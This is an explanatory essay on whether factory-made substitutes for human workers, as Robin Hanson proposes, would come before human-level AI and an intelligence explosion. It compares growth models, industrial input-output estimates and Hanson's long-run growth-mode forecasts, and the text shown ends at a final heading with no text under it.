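# Would labour from factories arrive before human-level AI and before an intelligence explosion?

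## What does "labour from factories" mean, and which events are being put in order?

"Labour from factories" is the economist Robin Hanson's name for factories being able to make substitutes for almost all human workers, much as they now make trucks and machine tools. His blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that this would bring the next great jump in economic growth. Factories can already make physical capital very fast, usually doubling it in a few weeks to a few months by his estimate. Human workers take far longer to raise and train, and more capital is of little use without more workers, so today's economies have to grow mainly through innovation. If factories could make the workers too, Hanson thinks it plausible that the economy would double every month or so, compared with about every fifteen years now. If an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a runaway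 pace, needs machines at least as smart as people, it would come only afterwards.

The post dates from about 2016. In it, Hanson mentions "my book", which is almost certainly *The Age of Em*, his first, about an economy run by software copies of human brains. That book was out by June 2016, when Econlib (2016) published a list of its weaknesses. The idea is older than the post. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a 1998 model by Hanson in which capital can convert into skilled labour.

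Hanson spends much of the post explaining why this cause deserves more attention than its rivals. He counts five occasions on which steady growth gave way to much faster growth, most recently at the start of industry, and suspects that each time some previously blocked feedback loop had become unblocked. But feedback loops are common. Dense cities produce more innovations, and some innovations allow taller buildings and so denser cities. Tutorial videos teach skills, and some of those skills are used to make better tutorial videos. Nearly all such loops have run without any great jump in growth. Hanson sees AI that improves AI as one more such loop, and he wants strong additional arguments before anyone singles it out. He treats manufactured workers differently because economists already have a standard growth model for them (the "AK model", in which output rises in proportion to capital).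 He allows that another rare loop might start first, and he finds it far from obvious that an intelligence explosion would produce a jump in growth at all.

These claims are about exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant proportion in each period and so always takes the same time to double. If an economy with an output of 100 doubles every fifteen years, growing by about 4.7% a year, its output is 200 after fifteen years, 400 after thirty and 800 after forty-five. With a doubling time of one month, the same economy would reach 800 in three months and 409,600 after a year, or twelve doublings. Hanson expects the new era to last only a year or so before something else changes. He gives a looser doubling time in another post, part of which appears in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where the economy doubles "every few months or faster".

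### Workers made in factories

"Labour from factories" means workers made in factories, whatever jobs they then do. Hanson imagines that we find a way to "make substitutes for almost all human workers in factories", where "in factories" could describe either where the substitutes are made or where the replaced humans worked. The context shows he means the first, because he has just contrasted capital, which we grow in factories, with people, whom we cannot grow there.

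The difference matters because automating factory jobs alone gives the economy a one-time gain. Suppose one worker in ten has a factory job, machines take over all of these jobs at little cost, and the displaced workers find other work. Everyone still has the factory goods, and the rest of the economy has a ninth more workers. This gain might take decades to arrive, and growth would be somewhat higher during that time. Afterwards, the size of the population again limits the number of workers, and there are again too few people to work with additional machines.

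When factories make workers, the labour shortage does not return. Some of this year's output is machine workers, which help produce next year's output, including more machine workers. The workforce's growth then depends on how much of its output the economy puts back into making workers, and no longer on births and schooling. This changes the growth rate of the whole economy, because the new workers can also staff the mines, power stations, haulage firms and offices that factories need.

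The words "almost all" therefore matter a lot in the definition. If every new robot plant needs a human inspector, eventually there will be none left to hire, and the number of plants can grow only as fast as the number of inspectors. How small the human share of the work must be to avoid this limit depends on how easily machines can replace it.

Manufactured workers also don't have to be robots. The workers in *The Age of Em* are mostly software, and factories make the computers that run them. By the same reasoning, a chip running an AI accountant counts as labour from a factory, as a robot welder does. But an economy with any number of AI accountants and no machine that can fix a pipe has only part of what Hanson describes.

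### Five events, each with two dates

People who disagree about the order are sometimes talking about different events, or about different dates for the same event. Five events come up repeatedly: the automation of factory work, the automation of AI research, human-level AI, labour from factories and an intelligence explosion. Each becomes possible when somebody can first do it at a cost worth paying, and becomes widespread later. The gap between those two dates varies a great deal between events.

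Factory work is automated, as the term is used here, when machines do the physical jobs on factory floors. This becomes possible when some plant can make its goods without people at a competitive cost, and widespread when most plants do so. Widespread automation could come many years after it first becomes possible, because owners have to build or refit the plants one by one.

AI research is automated when AI does the whole job of the people who develop AI, including choosing the experiments, writing and running the code, and working out what the results imply. Automating part of the job doesn't count. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, point out that software libraries and then AI coding tools took over parts of research work without dramatically accelerating science. Once AI can do the whole job, its use could become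 widespread soon afterwards. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), note that a developer who has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it straight away. By contrast, they think the world would need years to produce its first few million humanoid robots, even with a perfected design.

Human-level AI is AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Many writers call it AGI (artificial general intelligence), and Hanson calls it "artificial intelligence as capable as humans". A system that matches a good lawyer but costs ten times the lawyer's fee would not qualify. The definition does not cover manual work, so human-level AI could in principle exist for some time while people are still needed for manual work.

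Machines also replace people before AI reaches human level. In *Lognormal Jobs*, Hanson supposes that a computer needs a certain amount of computing power to do each kind of job, and that these requirements form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the power by ten. Computing power that grows exponentially moves along this scale at a constant speed, so computers become able to do more jobs at a fairly steady rate, and exponential growth may not cause a sudden wave of displacement. Hanson thinks displacement has been roughly this steady so far. He allows that jobs may clump at some levels of difficulty, which would cause bursts and lulls, but he doubts that many sit right at the limit of human ability. If he is right about the spread, machines could take over a large share of jobs well before any machine can do them all.

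Labour from factories becomes possible when factories can make substitutes for almost all workers for less than the workers cost. It is widespread when the substitutes do almost all the work. The time between the two depends on how fast the number of machine workers doubles. Growing from one million to four billion, slightly more than the human workforce, takes twelve doublings. At Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, that is a year. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the first doubling times at around a year, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it. At that pace the same growth takes twelve years, or fewer if the doublings speed up as they expect. For most of this period, the machines would have little effect on growth statistics. After eight doublings there would be 256 million machine workers, about 6% of the final number, and only from about then on would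 each doubling add noticeably to world output.

Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for robot factories building more and better robot factories, which partly overlaps with Hanson's idea. In their account, a robot population with unchanging technology grows at a constant rate, which is the kind of steady exponential growth Hanson has in mind. If robots also become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. An industrial explosion can therefore begin once there is labour from factories, and it accelerates as technology improves.

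The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

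Good's explosion starts from a machine far above the human level, but later writers have described explosions that start with less capable AI or need fewer resources. Hanson describes a "local" explosion in a passage from *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). In it, one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a world scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and then advance quickly. Erdil and Barnett discuss a "software-only singularity", elsewhere often called a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips find better algorithms, which let more of them run on the same chips, and so on. This loop needs AI that can do AI research, which may be a lower bar than AI that can do everything, and much of the dispute about order is over how much lower.

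An intelligence explosion becomes possible when each round of AI improvement brings on the next one faster. "Widespread" is an awkward word for an intelligence explosion, but there is a later date to watch for, when the results spread beyond data centres and change what the rest of the economy can produce. Yudkowsky insists that an intelligence explosion and a general economic speedup are separate theses, and that either could be true without the other.

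### The candidate orders

Most of the disagreement is between three positions. Hanson expects labour from factories to arrive before any intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, because research requires a very broad set of abilities. Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion first, because they think cognitive tasks, especially AI research, are easier to automate than physical ones.

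| Order | Holder | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Labour from factories first | Hanson | Human-level AI and, with it, labour from factories; an intelligence explosion later, if at all |
| Broad automation before research automation | Erdil and Barnett | A large share of ordinary jobs across the economy; then the whole of research, including AI research |
| Intelligence explosion first | Davidson and Hadshar | Cognitive work, especially AI research; an intelligence explosion; then robot factories and an industrial explosion |

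The positions in the table can overlap. Hanson could be right and so could Erdil and Barnett, because machines could take over "a large share" of jobs long before factories can produce a substitute for workers in "almost all" of them. Davidson and Hadshar place a stage between the intelligence explosion and the robot factories in which AI directs human manual workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving live advice. They guess that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold while people still do the manual work.

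Hanson's position also puts human-level AI and labour from factories very close together. He takes AI as capable as people to be enough to make manufactured workers possible, and he does not discuss whether less capable AI would be enough. His order therefore depends on whether one compares the dates when these events become possible or the dates when they happen. Suppose that the same AI makes both manufactured workers and an intelligence explosion possible in the same year. The explosion could then finish on existing chips while the first robot factories were still being built. Labour from factories would have become possible before the explosion or at the same time, but it would enter the economy after it.

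## Why would an economy that can build its own workers grow faster, and how much faster?

With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. Economists often show this with a formula for yearly output Y:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Here K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, power lines), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent a measures how strongly output responds to capital. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) in effect sets it at 0.3 for the United States. If capital doubles while technology and the workforce stay the same, output then rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. Ten doublings would give 1,024 times as much capital but only eight times as much output. Wear and tear would also be 1,024 times as large, so at some point replacing old machines would take everything people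 were willing to invest, and growth would stop. Rich countries keep growing because innovation keeps raising A.

### Buying workers with capital

Now suppose that a firm can buy a machine worker for c dollars, and that machine workers outnumber people so heavily that human labour no longer affects the total. The economy can divide its total capital W between equipment and workers as it likes, so W = K + c·L. At the best split, an extra dollar adds as much output when it buys equipment as when it buys workers. A dollar of equipment adds a·Y/K, and a dollar of workers adds (1−a)·Y/(c·L). These two amounts are equal when equipment makes up a share a of all capital and workers make up the rest, so 30% and 70% in the American case. Putting these shares back into the formula gives

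Y = A·a^a·((1−a)/c)^(1−a)·W = B·W

Everything in front of W is constant, so we can write it as a single number, B. Doubling W doubles both the equipment and the workers, so it doubles output. This is the AK model that Hanson refers to, with B and W replacing A and K, which already have other meanings here.

If people reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of all capital wears out each year, then W grows at the rate sB − d. This rate doesn't fall as the economy gets bigger, so growth can continue at the same pace until something outside the formula, such as a shortage of land, slows it.

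*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth theory, works out when firms would start buying such workers in a similar model. Firms build robots once the equipment per human worker exceeds c·a/(1−a), where c is the cost of a robot that replaces one worker and a is capital's share of income. Erdil and Besiroglu count $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers in the United States, or about $420,000 per worker. At that level, leaving out running costs and wear, robots would be worth building if they cost up to roughly $1 million for each worker replaced. Price is therefore a small obstacle compared with the fact that no robot can yet do most people's jobs. Trammell and Korinek add that if such a robot existed but was too expensive, rising wages would eventually make it worth buying.

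### What a doubling every month would require

Growth rates from here on are continuous unless stated otherwise. Output growing at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year (the natural logarithm of 2) doubles in one year, because growth compounds throughout the year. Doubling every month takes twelve times that rate, or 8.3 a year. Today's doubling time of fifteen years corresponds to a rate of 0.046 a year.

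If people reinvested everything and a tenth of all capital wore out each year, yearly doubling would need a B of about 0.8, and monthly doubling would need 8.4. An economy with a B of 8.4 produces goods worth as much as all its machines, buildings and machine workers about every six weeks. If people consumed half of the output, B would have to be twice as high. For comparison, the United States produced about $29 trillion in 2024 with roughly $70 trillion of capital, a ratio of about 0.4.

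In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson appeals to standard growth theory for his monthly figure but gives no calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers show what one might look like. They estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second would match a human brain. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if a worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output reinvested. At $15,000 a worker, reinvesting a fifth of output is enough. The same threshold implies a B of about 1.5, so an economy that reinvested everything and lost little to wear would double in five or six months.

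To get from there to one month, the price of a worker would have to fall to about $1,300. But at that price the best split gives each worker only about $560 worth of equipment, compared with $420,000 today. Even the $15,000 worker would have only about $6,400 worth. The formula lets cheap labour replace machinery without limit, but in real production a steelworks cannot replace its furnace with more steelworkers. So these very high growth rates come from applying the formula far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it.

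### Hanson's earlier estimate

Hanson had already worked out a much slower rate. His 1998 mailing-list post, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced what looks like an early version of the analysis. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which Erdil and Besiroglu date to 2001, splits capital into computers and everything else, and lets computers both assist human workers and replace them. It assumes that the population grows 1.5% a year, that general technology improves 1% a year and that computer prices halve every two years.

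In Hanson's model, world output without machine workers grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Adding machine workers raises growth to 45% a year and shortens the doubling time to 18 months. When Hanson makes output respond a fifth more strongly to every input, the doubling time falls to just under six months.

Hanson deliberately assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, unlike an AK model, so doubling the equipment, the computers and the workers raises output by only about 71%. The rapid growth comes mostly from the falling price of computers. If computer prices stayed constant, his formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year with machine workers, almost the same rate he finds without them. In the blog post, manufactured workers speed up growth even without falling computer prices, so the two arguments support each other less than they seem to.

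Hanson also tries variations of the model. If a small group of jobs stays human because customers want a person, the doubling time lengthens from 18 to 27 months. If technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate, the results become extremely sensitive to how much work shifts from people to machines. A very small shift cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger one makes growth keep accelerating. Such a model could at some point produce a doubling time of one month, but better technology would be the cause. The paper also leaves out wear and building time, which makes its growth rates somewhat too high.

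The paper's main result is 18 times slower than the monthly figure in the post, and its faster variant is still more than five times slower. The paper fits better with the looser "every few months or faster" in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Hanson's projection from past growth was also slower then, and he cites it to defend the 18 months. Its median had the economy moving to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, though he warned that the projection was very uncertain.

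### Automating production and automating research

Manufactured workers could do research as well as production, and their effect on growth depends heavily on which they do. Trammell and Korinek look at each case separately. When machines can replace people in production, growth jumps under almost any standard assumptions. In the simplest model, the growth rate depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number rises, the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

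Automating research but not production has much less certain effects. In the model that Trammell and Korinek use, more researchers produce faster progress, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The outcome depends on the ratio of the first effect to the second, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated at about one third for the US economy. At that value, machine researchers cannot keep growth going by themselves. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machine researchers, but each round of improvement is proportionally smaller than the last. With a population growing 1% a year, automating research would raise technology's long-run growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

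There could still be a large temporary surge in research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. They also point out that estimates of the ratio for chips and software alone are above one, which would be enough for runaway growth. Even a temporary surge, they add, might bring forward the machines that can do everything else.

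The case for acceleration is stronger if machines do both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth then speeds up without limit even if output rises less than in proportion to capital, as long as the exponent on capital is above about 0.68. This gives some support to Hanson's view that manufactured workers are more likely than an intelligence explosion to cause the next growth jump, because in standard growth theory automated production needs fewer special assumptions than automated research does.

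If land and minerals account for 5% of output and their supply is fixed, a formula like Hanson's no longer gives endless growth from capital alone. Each doubling of capital and machine workers then raises output by 93% instead of 100%. Output per dollar of capital falls by about 3.4% with every doubling, and by 29% after ten doublings, when capital is a thousand times as large. An economy doubling every year or two would therefore slow only gradually. In the long run growth depends on technology again, but Trammell and Korinek show that technology then has a much larger effect than it does when labour is the fixed input. With 1% technical progress a year, output would grow about 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

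They think natural resources are unlikely to put a hard limit on growth soon, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income and people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. But even if the planet as a whole has enough resources, mines and power stations may still be unable to expand fast enough in a given year.

### Counting what industries need

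Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses records of what industries actually buy, so he does not have to assume that workers can be swapped for machines without limit. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the full calculation in his earlier post *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His main source is the 2017 US input-output table, which lists how many dollars' worth of each product each of about 400 industries uses up per dollar of its own output. He adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out.

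He then supposes that labour is free and that nobody consumes anything. Every product goes into making something else, replaces something worn out, or adds new capacity. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together under these conditions.

A made-up economy with two products, metal and machines, shows how this works. Making $1 of machines uses up 50 cents of metal. Each year, a machine plant needs $1 of equipment for every $1 of machines it makes, and a metal works needs $2 of equipment for every $1 of metal it makes. All the equipment is machines.

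Suppose the machine plants make $200 worth of machines a year and use up $100 worth of metal, which the metal works have to make. The two industries each hold $200 worth of equipment, or $400 in all. The year's new machines are worth half of that, so the economy can grow at a rate of 0.5 a year if the new machines are split equally between the two industries. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, $40 worth of the new machines only replace old ones. The remaining $160 worth allow a rate of 0.4, and the economy doubles about every 21 months.

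The machine plant produces the value of its own equipment every year, but only if somebody else builds the metal works that supply it. An estimate based on the plant alone would therefore make growth look much faster than it is. Hanson's claim that factories can double capital in a few weeks to a few months may rest on a similar comparison between the value of a factory's output and the cost of the factory itself, but he doesn't explain where the claim comes from.

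Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year for the real US economy, or a doubling time of 1.1 years, if plants keep their current hours. If they ran around the clock as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance, the rate would be 0.85. If every plant ran every hour of the week, without stopping for maintenance, the rate would be 1.38 and the economy would double in six months. Doubling every month would take a rate six times as high as that. Binder's data therefore support doubling in about a year with existing methods, but not every month. Monthly doubling would depend on future technology, such as much faster production methods that robots might eventually design.

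The result is not specific to American industry. Binder repeats the calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data look unreliable. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The same data give a rate of 0.54 for the United States.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction about 20%, compared with 5%. Shops, restaurants and most other services would shrink or disappear from the growing part of the economy. Binder's growth rate is what such an economy could sustain once it existed, and he expects the transition to take several years.

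### Robots, chips, mines and building sites

Binder next adds the cost of machine workers, since labour would not really be free. He assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it can work around the clock. For the computing power that robots also need, he again uses Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, which implies that one server can replace around 130 workers. The server and its share of the data centre cost about $425,000. With these costs the growth rate falls only from 0.61 to 0.56, because robots and data centres together make up only about 2% of the fast-growing economy's output. If both cost ten times as much, the rate is 0.33 and the economy doubles in about two years.

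Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot earns back its cost in six weeks. This doesn't mean the economy would double every six weeks, because the robot earns that much only while human labour still costs $30 an hour and somebody else has already paid for the factory it works in. Once robots are plentiful, each extra robot needs extra equipment to work with, and its earnings fall until robots and equipment give the same return, which is the best split in the simple model.

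The computing estimate is less certain than the robot price. Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. If his central value is in the middle of that range, the upper end is a hundred times higher than the central value, far beyond Binder's tenfold case. A single factory or specialised machine could also slow chip production, which a broad industry average can hide. The most advanced chips depend on equipment with long delivery times, and more spending might not shorten these much. But in Trammell and Korinek's figures, AI computing capacity doubles every ten months, partly because chips improve. At that pace, 10 million virtual workers would become 165 million, the size of the US workforce, in about three and a half years. Chips could well hold back the first few doublings, but they seem unlikely to keep growth near today's rates permanently unless AI workers need far more computing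 power than brains do.

Mining gets more expensive as companies use up the best deposits. Binder models this by raising the amount of equipment that mines need. For plants on emergency hours, doubling that amount across all mining, including oil and gas, lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, and a tenfold rise lowers it to 0.32. Metals account for very little of this drop. Copper is the most worrying metal, because an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with about 0.5% today, and copper mines would need roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and Binder thinks realistic increases across all the metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

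Energy is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building the capital for just two doublings of the economy would use up most of the recoverable oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar power and batteries at the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45, and with nuclear power to 0.50. The solar figure is probably too high, because it includes only four hours of storage, which is not enough to last the night.

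Factories also take time to build, usually one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. During that time the materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing, which holds back growth a lot in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubled every month, steel that waited three months on a building site could have been turned into eight times its value elsewhere. At the growth rates Binder finds, delays matter less. When he assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, the growth rate on emergency hours falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

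The table shows how these steps add up in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, as growth rates per year with doubling times in brackets.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Current hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
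| Mines need twice the equipment | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

The third row is supposed to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but it looks too optimistic about the switch. It lowers the rate on emergency hours only to 0.70, while Binder's own figures for solar and nuclear power are 0.45 and 0.50. If building delays slow an all-electric economy by the same proportion, it would double in a little under two years, even with no consumption. Binder's 2026 article also puts the electric case closer to two years than one.

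The last row uses a textbook rule for how much people would save if they weighed consumption now against more consumption later. Binder's article gives a simpler example, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That example seems to start from a rate of about 0.8, without building delays. Halving the table's 0.59 instead gives a doubling time of 28 months. How much people save affects growth about as much as all the physical obstacles in the table combined, and it is hard to predict.

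These figures measure physical output, though Hanson writes of the economy doubling, which could mean either physical output or GDP. Binder does not convert his figures into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse as machines became plentiful. If cars became ten times cheaper while haircuts did not, people could buy ten times as many cars without spending more on them. An economy could therefore double its steel, machines and electricity every year while official GDP grew more slowly.

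### Two estimates from Forethought

Davidson and Hadshar's first doubling time of about a year comes from two much simpler estimates in their Forethought note.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what the factories cost. According to the note, US manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. These must be trillions, since Binder counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures in the whole economy, and a single large chip plant can cost more than $5.4 billion. The mistake does not affect the result, because only the ratio matters. (The formulas in the note's summary table are also upside down, but the worked examples use them the right way round.)

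At that ratio, manufacturing takes about 2.1 years to produce the value of its own capital, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as the doubling time. If new machines immediately started helping to make more machines, doubling would take about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten their 2.1-year estimate to about one year, mainly because superhuman AI managers might make factories two to four times as productive. This last adjustment is a guess, and it affects the final figure more than any other.

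The other estimate, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. They assume that it does six times as much work as a manual worker in the United States, who earns about $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and performs like the best employees. It would then earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this estimate because the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If factory owners normally spread that cost over ten years, and the number of factories has to double in one year, each robot's price has to cover about ten times as much of it. Building a factory in weeks would also be extremely expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in robot-making lowers it to about one.

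The agreement between these estimates and Binder's is only limited evidence that they are right, because the two are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory method, and Binder thanks Arnscheidt and Davidson for help with his project. Both groups also use the same kind of official data about capital. Binder's version is more convincing because it includes the mines, power stations and suppliers that a factory depends on, but it still covers only what existing methods would allow. How much faster robots could eventually multiply depends on learning and new technology, which a later section covers.

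### Who would buy it all, and who would allow it?

People might not want that much output, and growth would stop if owners stopped reinvesting. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, which would take between five and six years at one doubling every 20 months, so demand would not limit growth early on. At Hanson's faster pace of one doubling a month, the same increase would take less than four months, and owners would then need another reason to keep building.

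Competition between states could supply a reason to keep reinvesting. Suppose two countries start out equal, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. A government that fears its neighbour might therefore not feel free to stop. But an economy that builds factories mostly to keep ahead of a rival country would do less for ordinary people than its growth rate suggests.

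The need for human services need not slow the growth in machines either. Trammell and Korinek describe a case where machines make all the capital goods, but consumer goods still need both machines and people. If machines and people contribute equally and the stock of machines doubles every year, consumption doubles every two years. In other versions of the model, where machines are a poorer substitute for people, consumption stagnates while the number of machines soars. Binder answers a related worry, that some production tasks might be impossible to automate. If one task in twenty still needed people, and all the displaced workers could learn it and moved into it, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers.

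Regulation could slow growth much more directly. Governments might ban robots from certain jobs, refuse permits for mines and power lines, or restrict the AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but think this would take lasting cooperation between countries. Binder expects investors to move to wherever the rules are loosest, and stricter countries to fall behind. This argument seems right about a permanent worldwide ban but is less persuasive about delays, because permits, lawsuits and local opposition can hold up a power station for years without any cooperation between governments. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error when nobody knows whether human-level AI will come in 2030 or 2050, but a few years could determine whether factory-made workers or an intelligence explosion comes first.

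Binder shows what would be possible once machines can do all the work that production needs, but he says much less about how likely that is. He criticises a Nobel laureate's well-known estimate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, because it in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. But he accepts that the economists who forecast slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance this century of widespread automation followed by growth of more than 30% a year. They warn against much confidence in that figure, because it depends on applying growth models far beyond the conditions in which economists have been able to check them.

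## Does the history of growth point to labour from factories as the next jump?

Hanson also expects a jump because growth has jumped before, a reason that doesn't depend on any theory of machine labour. He worked this out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000). In his blog post about labour from factories, he uses the same history to argue about when the next jump will come, how large it will be and what will cause it. The history is much better evidence that growth rates can change than that manufactured workers will cause the next change.

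### Fitting two million years of output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson starts from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked out total output from population estimates, since income per person stayed near subsistence for most of history. Before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaces De Long's figures with two newer population estimates of about ten thousand people around 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The whole series has 54 data points.

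Hanson then fits the series with a few exponential curves, each representing a growth mode, a long period of steady growth. In the simplest version he adds the curves together. A fast-growing curve is too small to make a visible difference for a long time, but it eventually overtakes the slower ones, and total output then grows at its rate. Four curves fit well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious historical meaning. It seems to be needed only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for the sum of the other three to fit.

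Hanson therefore prefers a formula that can make a transition sudden or slow. It combines two curves x and y into

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch to the faster curve more abrupt, and a value near zero spreads it over a very long time. In Hanson's best fit, a is 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry, so industry takes over much more gradually. This version needs only three curves. The table gives the values from May 2000 and adds the growth of the largest animal brains for comparison.

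| Growth mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for the three-curve formula and 1.8% for the sum of four curves. He also tries a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising until output becomes infinite. Its average error is 10%, and it reaches infinity in 2004.

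The 6.3-year doubling time for industry looks odd, because the world economy took about fifteen years to double in the late twentieth century. Hanson replied on a mailing list that the transition to industry was only about half complete, and that growth at the halfway point is half as fast as it will eventually be. We can now check this against later data. With Hanson's fitted values, the formula gives growth of about 5.3% a year between 2000 and 2019, which would have multiplied world output by 2.7. According to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), output only doubled. Growth should have been speeding up towards a six-year doubling time, but it slowed slightly.

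### A forecast that got faster

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that it will resemble earlier modes in how much faster it is than the one before and in how many times output doubles before it arrives. Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's dates for the next mode are less consistent. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, but both years had passed by the May 2000 version. If he counts only the doublings that happen while a mode dominates, he gets 2067 and 2075. If he instead uses sixteen doublings, the number for animal brains, he gets 2072 or 2120, depending on how he counts.

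Hanson also checks what the method would have predicted from data up to 1900. The three-curve formula would have put the takeover by industry in about 2060 and predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. The sum of four curves would have predicted 35-fold growth. Hanson prefers the three-curve formula, although it did worse on this test. He concludes that the method is worse at predicting dates than growth rates, which seems fair.

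Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time has changed a lot. In June 1998, a mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years. By May 2000 the forecast was a week or two, and the December 2000 version of the paper has it "measured in days, not years". Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney forwarded to another mailing list in 2004, gives 7 to 16 days.

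| Date | Next doubling time | When the new mode should arrive |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within 50 years or so |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within the next century |
| December 2000 | Days | Within the next century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| About 2016 (the blog post) | A month or less | Within roughly the next century |

The change from weeks to days means little, because two weeks is fourteen days. The change from 1998 to May 2000 is much larger and probably comes mostly from Hanson's choice of formula. In the May 2000 version, the sum of four curves still gave a range from under three weeks to four years, close to the range he announced in 1998. The three-curve formula has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits only slightly better, with a total squared error 8.5% smaller, but choosing it shortens the slowest forecast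 by a factor of about ninety.

Hanson expects very little warning of the next jump. In an example from the 2004 essay, the world economy grows 6% in 2040 and 8% in 2042, a change people might just about notice, then 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. He accepts that this sounds crazy, but replies that forecasts of the earlier jumps would have sounded just as crazy at the time.

### Most feedback loops change nothing

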